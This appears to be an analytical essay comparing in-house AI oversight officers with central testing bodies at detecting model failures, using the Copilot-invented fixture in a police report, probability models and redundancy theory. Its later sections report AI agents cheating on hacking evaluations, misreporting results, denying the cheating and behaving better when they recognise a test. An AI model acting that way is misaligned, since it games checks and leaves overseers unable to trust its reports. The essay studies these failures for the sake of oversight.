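# Distributed AI Oversight Officers and Central Safety Bodies: Which Catches Model Failures?

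## Two places to look for a model failure

Organisations that want to know whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is misbehaving can look in two places. They can examine their own use of it through an oversight officer, a named person inside the organisation who is responsible for its AI risks. Or they can rely on a central safety body, an institute or regulator that tests models or collects reports about them for many users. No study has directly compared how well the two detect failures, so any comparison has to rest on indirect evidence.

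A model failure is behaviour by an AI system that is unsafe, unauthorised or seriously wrong. Some failures are due to misalignment, in which a model pursues ends or uses means that its developer or user did not want. Others are ordinary mistakes. The developer is the organisation that trains and supplies the model, and a deployer is any organisation that uses the model in its own work or product.

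In October 2025, an AI assistant's ordinary mistake entered a British police document. West Midlands Police had recommended that Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a council panel on the safety of sports events, keep Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters away from a football match at Aston Villa, and the group agreed on 16 October. The force then wrote a fuller case for a meeting on 24 October, citing a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United on 9 November 2023 that never took place. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, reports that the false match came from Microsoft Copilot.

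The error was easy to find, but its origin took longer to establish. The JC reported that Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told the committee on 1 December that the fixture had never happened. At the same session an MP, Paul Kohler, asked whether the force had run an AI search and put the result in the document. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, denied it, according to The JC. On 6 January Guildford told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He corrected this by letter on 12 January, 81 days after the force had submitted the document. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it. Nobody had authorised the use of Copilot, and those who knew of it had not at first told him.

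The user was best placed to catch the mistake earlier, since anyone can look up a fixture. In August 2026 the IOPC, the police conduct watchdog for England and Wales, was still investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate material from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The force's intelligence structure could also have caught the mistake, but the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke (2026), found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that some of the material had bypassed that structure and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. An AI oversight officer would have faced the same difficulty with less information, because unauthorised use does not appear in a register of approved tools.

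Microsoft, as Copilot's developer, may have logged the question and the answer, but it had no reason to know that the answer had gone into a police report. A central tester could have measured how often Copilot invents football matches without learning of this case.

### What each arrangement can observe

An oversight officer works inside the organisation that deploys the system and can see which staff use it, which decisions its outputs feed and, if the organisation keeps logs, the outputs themselves. Most of this is visible only once people start using the system, although the officer may also review a purchase or a pilot. The officer can restrict a use only within that organisation, and reports to the same management that wants the system to work.

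The chief AI officer of a US federal agency is an example. Under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, this officer can waive a safeguard for a particular use and must report the waiver, so the person who enforces the minimum standard may also waive it. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes some chief AI officers as career officials with dedicated staff, and others as acting officials or people who also hold another post, with unrelated duties and little support. Computer Weekly reports that some companies create a role for an AI governance lead, while others treat governance as a duty shared by everyone who handles AI. Only the companies with a governance lead have an oversight officer in the strict sense.

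A central safety body tests the model itself, not how it is used in a particular workplace. It can give a model the same task many times under controlled conditions and compare models from different developers. It often does this before release, but not always. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had released it for anyone to download, according to CAISI's parent agency, NIST. A central body answers to the government or institution that set it up, and it often has little authority. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that almost every evaluation body in the places it covered, none of which hosts a leading developer, lacked the power to act on its own results.

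The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a central body that tests models. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A central tester can audit a model with little more than access to it, but to monitor real use or reconstruct an incident, it needs records that developers and deployers hold.

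Two other groups can detect failures but fit neither description. The first is independent investigators, such as journalists, inspectors and parliamentary committees, who have no standing duty to watch AI, though some can compel answers. Guildford told MPs that he learned of Copilot's role while the force was responding to Cooke's inspection. The second is the people and firms that a failure harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that some diffuse harms come to light only if those affected complain. It cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents, though those people may include the providers' own engineers.

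### The detection chain

Detection has two parts: someone notices that something is wrong, and someone recognises that an AI system produced it. In the police case the two came at least six weeks apart. They belong to a longer chain:

1. A failure occurs.
2. Someone notices that something is wrong.
3. Someone attributes it to an AI system.
4. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
5. The record reaches a person or body outside the team concerned.
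6. A central collector combines it with other reports.
7. Someone with authority acts.

Most of these steps come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a funnel for public incident databases. In that funnel, an event must also fit the database's definitions before it counts. Each step receives only what passed the previous one, so losses multiply. If four-fifths of failures survived each of the six steps after the first, about 26 per cent would reach the end. The losses are also uneven, as Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply in English to get through far more often than slow harm to people whom few reporters cover.

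Records help people trace a failure to its source as well as report it. A West Midlands officer had thrown away the handwritten notes of a call with Dutch police about earlier disorder in Amsterdam. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had told the force, so it was harder to tell what an officer had misheard from what a machine had made up.

The case had lost some detail by the time it reached a central collector. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that assembles entries from news articles. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) is dated 4 March, and its AI-generated summary gives Copilot's false information as the cause of the ban. However, the West Ham match entered the file a week after the group had decided on the ban. The Home Affairs Committee did find that a police letter of 10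 October already contained some claims from an AI search.

An oversight officer can stop a failure early. If someone in the force had looked up the fixture on 22 October, they could have fixed the error by deleting one line, and no database would have recorded it. Failures caught internally tend to leave no public record, while those missed sometimes become news, so any count of public incidents makes officers look less effective than they are, by an unknown amount.

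### Misses, false alarms and denominators

A miss is an AI failure that nobody flags, and a false alarm is a flag raised when no AI failure occurred. Both were possible with the police document. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in it, including a claim that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. An investigator who had just heard about Copilot might well have blamed it for that figure too. But Guildford told MPs that the figure was a "professional assumption", and Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the force in connection with a different match, in Paris.

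A more sensitive monitor misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms, and when failures are rare, the false alarms soon outnumber the real ones. Suppose one output in 1,000 is a failure, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of failures and 1 per cent of sound outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, it will flag 90 of the 100 failures and 999 sound outputs, so about one alert in twelve is real. Someone has to read every alert, and Sidhu and colleagues expect the balance between sensitivity and workload to get harder to strike as systems grow. A part-time officer would presumably run into this problem sooner than an institute with a staff of testers.

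Even an accurate count of failures means little without a denominator, the number of uses or test runs in which a failure could have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues separate three quantities that raw incident counts run together, which in simple form multiply:

*reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported*

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies on submissions, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55 per cent increase that Schwab and colleagues cite as a sign of rising harm. Growth in the use of AI or greater willingness to report incidents could explain the whole increase, even if no system became more dangerous. A central tester knows how many runs produced the failures it finds because it sets that number itself, but test runs are not real uses. An officer can count real uses if the organisation logs them, while people who collect news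 reports usually have to estimate the number.

The numerator is also hard to count, because definitions of "incident" differ. The AI Incident Database uses a broad one that covers events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm, as well as near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD counts an incident only where harm followed, and classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards. Legal definitions are narrower. A "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, covers "critical safety incidents", such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic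 risk, so an invented football match would fall well short of its threshold.

Incident totals depend heavily on definitions and counting rules. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns a month later can be counted as a new event. A single entry can also cover many instances. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found twelve matching entries for 2025. They took these to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

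### Local, built-in and scattered failures

Whether an officer or a central body has the better chance depends heavily on the sort of failure.

Local failures depend on the setting in which someone uses the model. Langevin discusses the example of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a program that predicts which veterans are at raised risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Checking whether its flags are right requires information about those particular veterans, and the department holds their records. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for CAISI, concludes that tests before release are useful but mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics. It adds that a model may give different answers to the same input. A tester who repeated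 the police query might have received a correct fixture list.

Built-in failures come with the model wherever it runs. Schwab and colleagues argue that training fixes a model's dangerous capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that they "are not visible from any single application". The last point is slightly overstated, because a deployer may well run into a built-in fault but lacks a way to tell whether it is a general defect or a local accident. Central testing can provide one. In July 2026 the UK AISI disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A deployer with one odd log entry would have struggled to recognise that pattern. But central testers have to contend with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues note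 that this has already raised doubts about whether some models behave the same way in use as under test.

Scattered failures show up only when someone combines reports from many places, because each case looks trivial or ambiguous alone. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No claimant has the money to pursue a case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. An officer at the lender could find the pattern in its files if that lender made all the decisions, but if twenty lenders each made a few, only a central collector could find it. Yet Schwab and colleagues, citing a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act, report that neither law provides a way to pool related incidents that individually fall below the reporting threshold.

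The Copilot case fits more than one group. The tendency to invent facts is built in, and a central test can measure it. The harm was local, because it came from a police force presenting one invented fact to a safety panel. If other forces had made similar mistakes and quietly corrected them, the failure would also be scattered, but nobody would know that yet.

Most systems mix the two arrangements. In the US government, OMB sets policy centrally and each agency runs its own compliance. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's procurement, to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase. Under the EU AI Act, both developers and deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, so what those authorities learn depends partly on what a deployer's staff notice. It is therefore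 useful to compare the separate steps in detecting a failure. An agency might learn from a CAISI evaluation that a model makes things up, and still need someone on its own staff to discover that an employee has pasted made-up output into a report.

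## What probability and organisation theory predict

The number of uses, the failure rate and the share of failures reported all affect who detects a failure. Suppose a central laboratory tests a model and 200 deployers use it in their work. The model fails in a particular way once in every 100,000 sessions, where a session is one use from start to finish.

### One rare failure, in a laboratory and in 200 workplaces

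The laboratory begins with 1,000 ordinary tests that resemble everyday sessions. If each run fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

With *p* at 1 in 100,000 and *n* at 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 per cent, so the laboratory will almost certainly see none. It can greatly improve its chances with tests designed to provoke the failure, for instance by giving the model a goal that it can reach only by breaking a rule. If those tests raise the failure rate to 1 in 200, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 runs rises to about 99 per cent.

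A test with no failures still limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. Statisticians estimate that limit with the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* runs without a failure. The bound is the rate *p* at which *n* clean runs would happen only 5 per cent of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean ordinary runs, the laboratory can rule out rates above about 1 in 333, but the true rate in this example is 300 times lower. It would need about 300,000 clean runs to rule out rates above 1 in 100,000.

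The bound holds only for the model version and conditions that the laboratory tested. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers already adjust their models almost weekly. Strictly speaking, each adjustment resets the count of clean runs to zero.

Designed tests also have weaknesses. The laboratory has to think of the right conditions, and if it has only an even chance of doing so, its chance of detection drops from 99 per cent to about 50. The model also has to behave under test as it does in use. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, the failure rate under test falls to 1 in 2,000 and the chance of detection to 39 per cent. A laboratory that saw five failures in 1,000 designed runs would know that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

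The deployers see far more of the model. If each handles 50,000 sessions a year, they handle 10 million between them, and about 100 of those will contain the failure. That is an average of half a failure per deployer, and about 61 per cent of deployers will have none at all in a given year. Suppose that staff notice 5 per cent of the failures and report 10 per cent of those they notice to a central collector. Both figures are made up, though researchers have measured similar rates in medicine and aviation. The collector can then expect

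*100 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 reports a year*

One report could be a fluke, so suppose the collector needs three in a year before it recognises a pattern. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number of reports when the events are rare and independent and only their average, λ, is known:

*P(k reports) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!*

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (with 0! equal to 1). The chance of three or more reports is 1 minus the combined chances of none, one and two.

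| Reports in a year | 10 per cent reported (λ = 0.5) | 50 per cent reported (λ = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 8.2% |
| One | 30.3% | 20.5% |
| Two | 7.6% | 25.7% |
| Three or more | 1.4% | 45.6% |

Raising the reporting rate from 10 to 50 per cent lifts the chance of seeing the pattern from about 1.4 per cent to about 46 per cent. If the collector keeps old reports, the average wait for the third one falls from six years to a little over 14 months. Noticing more failures would help just as much, since staff who noticed 25 per cent of failures and still reported only a tenth of those they noticed would also produce 2.5 reports a year. With both improvements, the collector could expect 12.5 reports a year and would almost never miss the pattern.

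A single oversight officer has almost no chance of seeing it. On these figures, each officer notices one such failure every 40 years on average, and the chance that any of the 200 notices three in the same year is about 1 in 2,000.

That conclusion depends on assuming that the failure rate is the same everywhere, that each failure, noticing and report is independent of the others, that the collector recognises when differently worded reports describe the same fault, and that no reports are mistaken. The first assumption matters most. If all 100 failures were instead split evenly between two deployers whose work happens to trigger the fault, each of their officers would notice 2.5 failures on average, and there would be about a 70 per cent chance that at least one officer noticed three or more within the year. The central collector would still receive half a report on average.

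### When any reviewer can raise the alarm

An organisation can also put several reviewers on the same sessions. Let each reviewer catch a share *q* of failures and wrongly flag a share *f* of sound sessions. If *k* reviewers work independently and any one of them can raise the alarm, then

*chance of catching a failure = 1 − (1 − q)^k*

*chance of a false alarm on a sound session = 1 − (1 − f)^k*

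Each added reviewer increases both the number of failures caught and the number of false alarms. Suppose each reviewer checks all 10 million sessions in the example, catches 40 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound sessions.

| Rule | Failures flagged, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 200,000 |
| Three reviewers, any one can raise the alarm | 78 | 588,000 |
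| Three reviewers, two must agree | 35 | 11,800 |
| Three reviewers, all must agree | 6 | 80 |

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this trade-off in organisations that accept or reject projects. In a polyarchy, any one unit can accept a project. In a hierarchy, the lower level must approve a project before it goes to the upper level, which must also approve it. A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy. If "accept" becomes "raise an alarm", a polyarchy catches more failures and raises more false alarms, as in the table.

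With two reviewers, the two systems treat a session differently only when the reviewers disagree. In a 1985 draft of the same paper, Sah and Stiglitz show that the choice comes down to whether acting on those disagreements pays on average. For alarms, the condition for acting on a single flag is

*a × V × q(1 − q) > (1 − a) × C × f(1 − f)*

where *a* is the share of sessions that contain a failure, *V* is the value of catching one and *C* is the cost of a false alarm. With the numbers above, catching a failure has to be worth about 8,200 false alarms. An AI agent breaking into a hospital's network might well meet that standard, but a wrong fixture in a draft document probably would not.

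A hierarchy also requires fewer reviews than a polyarchy. In a hierarchy, the second reviewer checks only what the first flagged, so covering 10 million sessions takes about 10.2 million reviews. In a polyarchy, the second reviewer checks everything the first let pass, so the total is about 19.8 million. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) derive these workloads in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* and find that a committee should require more members to agree when good projects are scarcer. Rare failures correspond to scarce good projects, so the result favours confirming an alarm before acting on it, unless a miss would be very harmful.

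People may also adjust their standards to the system they work in. The 1985 draft shows that units in a polyarchy become more cautious about accepting projects, because nobody rechecks an acceptance and because other units have already rejected some of the projects that reach them. Similarly, an officer has reason to wait for strong evidence if a report immediately shuts a system down, but can report weaker suspicions if a central body checks them first. Central checking might therefore raise the reporting rate, which had a large effect in the worked example.

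In these models, reviewers can pass on only a yes or a no. A real report can include the transcript and the circumstances, so a collector with two detailed reports may learn more than a collector with ten yes-or-no answers.

### Local knowledge and useful duplication

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to expect that people close to the work will notice more. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued against central economic planning because the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among people who each know the circumstances of their own time and place. Much of that knowledge is lost when officials turn it into statistics for a central board, so he concluded that decisions should rest with the people who have it. For AI, that would favour the oversight officer. A housing clerk might know that the council demolished a certain block last year, while a central tester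 would see nothing wrong with the model's letter to a tenant there.

However, Hayek accepted that the person on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy. Prices supply that information, since a manufacturer can respond to a rise in the price of tin without knowing what caused it. An oversight officer has no similar signal that a dozen other deployers have had the same strange output this month. A reporting system would have to provide one, and it would do so badly at the noticing and reporting rates in the worked example. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger for local failures than for scattered ones.

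Redundancy is another argument for having both distributed officers and a central body. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication and overlap in government, which reformers usually treated as waste. He opened with a flight whose pilot landed safely despite a faulty rudder by using other features of the aircraft. A commercial airliner, he wrote, "is a very redundant system", and that makes it reliable. Jonathan Bendor later gave a numerical example, quoted on fs.blog. If a car's single brake circuit fails one time in ten, adding a second independent circuit cuts the chance of having no brakes to 1 in 100, and adding a third cuts it to 1 in 1,000.

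By the same arithmetic, if an oversight officer and a central tester each catch 40 per cent of some kind of failure, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 64 per cent. Having both check for the same failures adds 24 percentage points over either one alone, even though the duplication looks wasteful in a budget.

### Watchers that fail together

The brake calculation depends on the circuits failing independently. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons. First, the added parts may share a weakness with the old ones, as when an accident destroyed the section of a DC-10's fuselage that carried all three of its hydraulic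 lines. Second, people check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. Third, people who feel safer take more risks.

The second problem could plausibly arise between officers and central bodies. A deployer's officer may skip checks because a national institute has tested the model, while the institute may leave workplace failures to the officers. If each would catch 40 per cent of failures working alone but only 20 per cent when relying on the other, together they catch 36 per cent, which is less than either would catch alone. To match the 40 per cent, each would have to catch about 22.5 per cent.

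Ting (2003) points out in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* that earlier theories of redundancy could not show this effect because they took each agency's effort as given. According to a short economic model in *Redundancy and Reliability*, once watchers can choose how hard to work, free-riding alone can make a system with more watchers less reliable. Whether it does depends on how much each watcher reduces its effort when another is added.

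Norman's example of such relaxation is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review the craft, and Norman suspects that the problem got through partly because there were so many of them. A source of error the reviewers shared would explain the crash equally well, since reviewers who all compare a part with the same wrong drawing will approve it however carefully they look.

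How strong shirking is in practice remains an open question, and this was the main point of Matthew Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed one assumption, making each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, and a force of six was no longer useless. When the parallel formula is used to combine the guards, Sagan's version peaks at 84 per cent with two guards and Bunn's at about 92 per cent with five. Bunn noted that no public data existed to show which curve was right.

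Bunn also listed ways that more guards can help. A larger force can require two people to be present for every critical task, and guards who think they can win are less likely to run away. He proposed measuring the effect with mock attacks. A deployer could similarly plant known failures in its logs and count how many its officer finds with and without a central test report.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) examined Sagan's mechanisms separately by simulating a site whose managers keep hiring guards until people feel secure. Common-mode error, which in this model means guards secretly working for the attackers, was enough to make the policy backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the backfire worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the site more exposed to common-mode error. The result depends partly on the assumption that the capacity to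 vet and supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions but cannot show that real guards behave that way.

Engineers have studied shared weaknesses more closely. They call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. NASA's Harry Jones (2025) writes in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that such faults typically account for about a tenth of all failures. Redundancy cannot reduce a system's failure rate below the rate at which these faults occur, and adding identical units beyond two or three usually helps little. When a highly redundant system fails completely, the reason is usually a common-cause failure.

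Deployers who all use one model and one vendor's monitor are in a similar position. US federal agencies would be too, to the extent that they buy from the same vendors. A built-in fault in the shared model at least produces a pattern that a central collector could find. The shared monitor is a bigger problem because it can hide the fault from everyone at once. If the monitor runs on the model it watches, it may also classify that model's mistakes as correct.

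In the worked example, staff at the 200 deployers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a given failure. Suppose instead that they all rely on one monitor, which has a 5 per cent chance of recognising this kind of failure. If it does, it flags all 100 cases; otherwise it flags none. The average number noticed is still five. With 10 per cent of noticed failures reported, the chance of three reports rises from 1.4 to about 5 per cent, because a monitor that works produces about ten reports at once. But if deployers report 50 per cent, the chance stays at 5 per cent, compared with 46 per cent under independent noticing, because they still have nothing to report when the monitor misses the failure.

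Jones recommends using components that differ in technology and manufacturer, and keeping them apart. If ten vendors each supplied 20 of the deployers, and each monitor had an independent 5 per cent chance of recognising the failure, the chance of three reports at the higher reporting rate would be about 36 per cent. Real monitors would fall between these cases, since different vendors may still train them on similar data and check for the same published list of problems.

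Central testing can also be a common cause of failure. If 200 deployers reduce their own checks because one institute found nothing, they all share the gaps in its tests. Having several testers helps only if they think differently. If each of five testers has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of the conditions that expose a fault, the chance that at least one does is about 67 per cent when their ideas are independent, but still 20 per cent when they all use the same set of tests.

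### Should AI governance be centralised?

Most writing on centralising AI governance is about who should make and enforce rules, with only occasional discussion of detection. In the most general treatment, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade, environmental and other international bodies to ask whether AI should have a single global institution.

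Their arguments in favour of a central body are that it has more influence over governments and avoids duplicated spending. The World Trade Organization, for example, became so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with its rules. Separate bodies each have to hire their own machine-learning experts, who are scarce, and poorer countries and campaign groups cannot afford to attend every forum. The shortage of experts also applies to testing, since 200 deployers could hardly each employ a team able to design the tests in the worked example.

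Separate institutions can also miss harms that fall between their remits. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for the chemicals that damaged it. Hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to amend the treaty. An oversight officer who checks only whether a tool meets the organisation's own goals could similarly overlook harm to outsiders.

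Cihon and colleagues argue against centralisation because large institutions are slow to set up and hard to change. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The round of talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, everything in its charge suffers. Separate institutions would fail as badly only if they all failed at once. The common-cause argument weakens that last claim, because institutions that rely on the same developers for access and information could well fail together.

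Some of their considerations can support either side. Having many forums lets a powerful company or state pick the most lenient, but it also gives frustrated reformers other places to try. Lobbyists may find one body easier to capture, yet only the richest can send people to twenty bodies. A central body must also choose between breadth and depth, since strict demands drive members away and loose ones achieve little. A collector of AI incident reports would face a similar choice, because long compulsory forms might reduce the number of reports, while short voluntary ones might omit the details it needs to match them.

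Cihon and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how the institution is designed, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They do not firmly favour either arrangement, and for now they recommend watching whether existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to.

Ball makes a more pointed case against a central government regulator for the most advanced AI. The political objection is that regulators tend to depend on the expertise of the firms they regulate, and that many other groups would want to use such a body for their own ends. Lawyers, doctors and teachers, for example, could press it to require a licensed human to review AI work that competes with theirs. The practical objection is that government agencies adopt new technology slowly and legislatures often underfund them. Ball's example is the US Bureau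 of Industry and Security, which uses outdated computer systems to enforce export controls on AI chips and has too little money despite support from both parties.

These objections are weaker against a body that only tests. An interest group has much less to gain from an institute that cannot ban products or write licensing rules, though such an institute can still come to depend on developers for early access to their models. Ball also concedes that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had recruited capable experts.

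Ball also thinks that watching AI users is not enough. Suppose criminals use AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law deals only with misuse, the police have to chase each case separately, and the developer may have no duty to prevent the next one. It would be more efficient for the developer to act. For the same reason, an officer who finds a built-in fault needs a way to get the developer to fix it.

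Ball instead proposes that competing private bodies, authorised and supervised by government, certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. One reason for the proposal is that a neutral go-between might learn more. Companies may withhold sensitive information from a regulator that could use it against them, and sharing it directly with competitors could raise antitrust problems. If that is right, who runs the central collector could affect the reporting rate as much as any legal duty to report.

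Competition among certifiers could also bring the variety of tests that one institute lacks. But developers would choose their certifier, partly on cost, so each certifier would have a reason to scrutinise them less. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but government supervisors would have to make them work with the same public funding and expertise that Ball expects to fall short.

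## What central testing finds and misses

Central testers follow much the same steps whatever they are looking for. They get access to a model, choose tasks, decide which tools and safeguards the model will have, run each task several times, score the results and publish some of them. AISI followed all these steps in a hacking test whose results it published on 1 December 2026.

### One test from start to finish

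The task was to break into Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated company network for practice attacks). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range to date, with stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, reviewed the design.

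AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. It tested the model from 10 to 13 November, a few days before the launch. Developers can also limit how much a tester sees. In a separate study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI did not have full access to the reasoning text that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 write as they work.

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict help with hacking, because it wanted to measure the model's ability and not the strength of OpenAI's filters. The agents worked without human help, and nobody defended the network against them. A setup error also gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. It ran the task repeatedly with three OpenAI models, and Constantin gives these results:

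| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all twelve attempts, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably above about 78 per cent, though not necessarily 100 per cent. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a model with a true rate below about 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

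A dozen runs at the median cost come to about $2,000, which many deployers could afford. Few could afford the five months of specialist work needed to build the range, but an institute can build it once and use it on every new model. The range may not stay useful for long. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Two models now succeed every time, so the range can be used to compare them only on speed and cost.

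AISI had told the models to break in, so their success showed a dangerous ability rather than a model failure. Such abilities are useful to know about, but they are different from misalignment. To find misalignment, testers have to look at what a model does without being asked.

OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber capability when it launched the model. AISI said its results supported the rating, but it published them about two weeks after the launch. A company that adopted the model on the first day had no independent result to check OpenAI's rating against.

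### Checking how a model succeeded

A high score means little if the model broke the rules to get it. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, and the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal. In its cyber tests, AISI had an AI monitor read the full record of each run. It adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also checked the monitor against cheating that people had already found, to estimate how much it missed.

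Every model in that study sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI treats its rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. Staff also read transcripts by hand before the institute publishes any capability result. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has got into its published results, though it cannot know about cheating that neither the monitor nor the staff noticed.

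When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. An oversight officer who asks an AI agent whether it followed the rules therefore gets weak evidence, even if the answer sounds candid.

CAISI built a similar tool to search the logs of its own agent tests. It found models that had obtained the solution and models that had satisfied the scoring program without doing the task properly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that CAISI's audit found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs from Cybench, a public set of hacking problems.

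Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, then found far more cheating. The study gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating. The models had therefore properly solved only 26.1 per cent of the tasks.

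CAISI's 0.3 per cent is a share of all logs, while Kouremetis's 37.1 per cent is a share of passes. Cheated passes make up about 15 per cent of all runs in the later study, still some 50 times CAISI's figure. The audits may have covered different models with different access to the internet, so the gap does not show that CAISI overlooked most of the cheating in its logs. But anyone who had used CAISI's figure to judge the later models would have greatly underestimated how often they cheated.

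Kouremetis also tested telling the models not to cheat, which any deployer could try. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions. An officer could reasonably add such a warning to an agent's instructions, but would still need to check the logs.

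Checking takes time, and even a careful reader can make mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) first assumed that some of the automatic grader's cheating flags against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were errors. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. AISI worries that rapid releases will leave outside testers too little time for this work. In October 2026 it introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript.

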